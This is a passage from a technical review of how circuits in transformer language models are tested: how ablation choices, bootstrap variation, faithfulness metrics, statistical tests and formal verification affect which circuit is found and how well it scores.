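### How much depends on the ablation?

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that go into testing a circuit, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, what to replace them with, and at which word positions. It reviews seven earlier studies, no two of which made the same choices.

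Wang and colleagues had reported that their IOI circuit recovers 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. They had replaced nodes outside the circuit with average activations and treated each word position separately. Miller and colleagues varied this procedure:

- Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score, to a median well above 100% when they kept the word positions separate.
- Using activations from another prompt instead of averages lowered it, although the drop was statistically significant only for nodes.
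- Ignoring word positions lowered it.
- Computing the averages from more prompts raised it.

The score also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 80%. Dividing on each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. On real IOI prompts, some individual scores were in the tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the model's logit difference is close to zero.

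The choice of ablation method can also change which circuit is correct. In the compiled transformer that computes the fraction of "x" characters, the only useful information that one edge carries to an attention head is each character's position. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the edge's activations with those from another prompt preserves this information, and the circuit doesn't need the edge. Zero ablation erases the information, which makes the edge necessary.

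Conmy and colleagues had searched for circuits by replacing activations with those from other prompts, but compared the results with the circuit that zero ablation requires. Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation for the search and the reference circuit, and scored edges instead of nodes. ACDC, the learned mask and the gradient score then all recovered the circuits of both compiled programs perfectly. The low scores for these two programs in the 2023 comparison therefore came largely from how it was set up.

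Miller and colleagues reply to their own objection by treating the ablation as part of the question. They recommend zero ablation for finding the parts that determine that a name should come next, and mean ablation for finding the parts that determine which name, given that a name comes next. This is a good answer when two ablations remove different information. It doesn't help when scores depend on the order of averaging or the number of reference prompts, because those choices don't change the question.

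### Different runs, different circuits

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change with the data. They computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. For EAP's estimates of the same effects, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

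They then ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap datasets, each made by drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement. For a pair of circuits, on average, 56% of the edges found in at least one were found in both. The overlap was higher when they generated new datasets (79%) or paraphrased the prompts (80%).

That difference is surprising because two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size and kind. The averages are not fully comparable, since the paraphrasing experiment left out subject-verb agreement.

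The choice of settings also affected which circuit was found. Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of EAP and EAP-IG on an instruction-tuned Llama model with a billion parameters. On the year-range task, the circuits' overlap with the most typical circuit was as low as 9%, although most of them gave a different answer from the model on only about 20% of prompts. On IOI, the overlap fell to 7%, but those circuits had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their low overlap is weak evidence about how much working circuits vary.

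Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

Another reply, from Bayat Makou and colleagues, is that circuits with different edges can carry out the same computation. They used ACDC on a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence of random words and must continue it when its beginning reappears. The words came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of all four. With five Pythia models and three sets of prompts for each of these five conditions, they obtained 75 circuits.

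In every model, two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands, suggesting that circuits might specialise by frequency. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the overlaps were 38.5% and 36.6%. To test whether this difference mattered, the researchers added the edges found for only one band to the edges found in all five conditions. Accuracy on the other bands rose by 81% to 97% as much as on the band those edges came from. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy.

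This could just mean that the test cannot detect separate mechanisms. To check, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy from the prompt, and another meant it should answer from a memorised list. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the model used different parts for the two rules, and the same test detected the difference.

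The result is better evidence about what a circuit computes than about its individual edges. Of the edges specific to one band, only 1% to 2% appeared in all three runs, compared with 57% to 82% of the edges common to all conditions. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore suggest repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select. They also recommend testing only those edges, because keeping every outgoing edge of each selected node raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

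### Looking for stable circuits with gradients

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, try to make circuits less dependent on the wording of prompts. For each of 100 examples of a task, they compute gradients with respect to the model's weights and average them over five paraphrases. They then analyse the attention heads and the MLP weights of each layer separately. In each group, singular value decomposition finds the few directions that account for 95% of the squared gradients. The score of unit $u$ in group $B$ is

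$$I(u)=\text{consistency}(B)\times\text{share}(u).$$

Consistency is high when the group's gradients point the same way across examples. The share measures how much of the main directions lies in the unit's weights, adjusted for the number of weights.

The ranking needs no counterfactual prompts. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, its top ten heads all belong to the 26-head circuit that researchers found by hand, as do the top ten from EAP-IG. Ranking heads by the size of the same gradients did much worse.

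However, the main experiments measure how quickly each ranking finds influential heads, not how much the rankings from different sets of paraphrases overlap, so they are weak evidence of greater stability. Unlike attribution patching, the score uses a gradient with respect to weights, which does not estimate the effect of an ablation. The causal evidence comes from patching the selected heads afterwards.

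### Can a better score select a worse circuit?

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether faithfulness scores can rank a worse circuit above a better one. They compared pairs of equally large circuits on faithfulness, measured as the KL divergence from the full model on 100 prompts, and on a behavioural test. The behavioural test usually measured how often a circuit gave the same answer as the model on 100 other prompts. For the year-range task, it checked whether the answer was a later year. A pair counts as misranked when the circuit with the better faithfulness score does worse on the behavioural test.

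EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a learned mask over edges were each run 30 times on four tasks in pretrained language models. For pairs of circuits from the same method, the table shows how often the circuit with higher faithfulness scored lower on the behavioural test, and by how many percentage points. The column headings give the ablation used to measure faithfulness.

| Method | Other prompt: misranked (%) | Other prompt: points lost | Zero: misranked (%) | Zero: points lost |
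|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 1.82 | 44.1 | 4.07 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 1.10 | 37.6 | 1.44 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 0.87 | 39.9 | 1.40 |
| Learned mask | 13.2 | 1.96 | 42.9 | 11.75 |

With activations from another prompt, the loss is only one or two points, or one or two of the 100 test prompts. Many of these errors are therefore near-ties. KL divergence and answer agreement also measure different things, since a tiny change in probabilities can flip a close decision.

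The stronger evidence comes from InterpBench, a set of small models with known circuits. Geng and colleagues replaced some parts of each circuit with others, without changing its size. In one model, zero ablation gave the altered circuit a better score than the true one in 72% of comparisons, although the misranked circuits agreed with the model 61 points less often on average. When they used activations from other prompts instead of zeros, the true circuit lost at most 9.3% of comparisons in any of the ten models, and by less than half a point on average. This method had an advantage, because the behavioural test also used it.

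Geng and colleagues describe a problem they call context distortion. A circuit's parts still take input from parts outside it, so replacing those inputs changes what the circuit's parts compute. A circuit may score well because it works with the replaced inputs, rather than because it reflects how the model normally works.

To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. In 96 cases, the score then ranked the better circuit higher, and the same restoration also worked on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. This is good evidence that signals outside the circuits can determine the ranking. It is weaker evidence about how often they cause misranking, because the search tried up to 50 restorations per pair. It would help to know how often the same search reverses correct rankings.

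Researchers would catch many poor circuits by scoring them under several ablations, checking their answers directly, and including the outside inputs they depend on. But checking answers is also a comparison of outputs, so it cannot distinguish two circuits that give the same answers in different ways.

### Statistical tests and known circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual requirements into statistical tests. The three strictest are:

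- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should outscore the full model about as often as the reverse, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points around 50%.
- Independence: once the circuit is ablated, the score of the remaining model should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing an edge from the circuit should usually matter more than removing an edge from a random path that one has added to it.

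They applied the tests to the two compiled circuits and to four that people had found by hand.

| Test | Compiled circuits | Induction | Python documentation | IOI | Range of years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Despite the failures, the circuits aren't arbitrary, since the IOI and year-range circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. However, Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and half of the year-range circuit's without much loss of faithfulness.

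A failed test is more informative than a passed one. A circuit passes unless the data provide strong evidence against it, so passing is easier with little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real defect. But with enough data, the equivalence test will reject any circuit whose chance of outscoring the model is even slightly outside the tolerance.

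Shi and colleagues also found that damage from ablation can be misleading. When they replaced activations with ones from counterfactual prompts, ablating the whole model did less harm on IOI and the year-range task than ablating the circuit alone. This did not happen with zero ablation. A large drop in performance after removing a circuit shows that the circuit matters while the rest of the model is intact, but not that it contains everything needed for the task.

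Compiled models and InterpBench can expose a bad method. For one InterpBench model, EAP's circuits agreed with the model only 26% of the time, while EAP-IG's always did. But good results on such models may not carry over to other models. Geng and colleagues found that, with activations from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 18.0% of pairs in the pretrained models and 8.7% in InterpBench.

### Circuits with proofs

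Most tests check a finite number of prompts. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that a circuit $C$ stays close to the full network $G$ throughout a region of inputs:

$$\lVert f_C(z)-f_G(z)\rVert\le\delta\quad\text{for every } z \text{ within distance } \varepsilon \text{ of a chosen input}.$$

They join the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than $\delta$ in this region. A greedy search removes a part only if the proof still succeeds without it.

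They compared this with the same search using sampled inputs, on image networks small enough for the verifier to handle. All the circuits found with proofs met the bound throughout the region, and the third column shows how many of those found by sampling did.

| Images | Circuit size, sampled / proved | Sampled circuits that held (%) | Time with proofs (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5 | 50 |
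| Handwritten digits | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2 | 10 |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6 | 17 |
| Runways | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5 | 3 |

Circuits with the guarantee are thus only slightly larger, but finding them takes far longer than the sampled search, which took less than a second on average. Current verifiers cannot handle large language models.

A similar proof covers the replacement values. It guarantees that the circuit stays close to the model for every set of activations outside the circuit that some input in a region could produce. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on one particular replacement, although researchers still have to choose the region.

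Hadad and colleagues also distinguish several meanings of "minimal". In the toy XOR network, the circuit $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$ fails if any single node is missing, so a search that removes one node at a time would stop there. But $v_2$ and $v_3$ cancel, so removing both leaves a correct circuit. A single greedy pass always avoids this problem if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that this property holds when a circuit must satisfy both guarantees and the regions meet certain conditions. It may not hold in ordinary tests, where adding a head that works against the right answer can lower faithfulness.

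*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that the discovered circuit stays stable under specified changes to the examples used to find it. That guarantee addresses the variation that Méloux and colleagues measured. The paper warns that people could mistake a certified circuit for a complete account of the model, when it may capture only part of the computation.

Even a proof that covers every input would not establish how the network computes its output. In the XOR network, $v_1$ alone and the pair $v_2$ and $v_4$ would both pass. Requiring the smallest possible circuit would select $v_1$ only because it is smaller, while the intact network still combines all six nodes.
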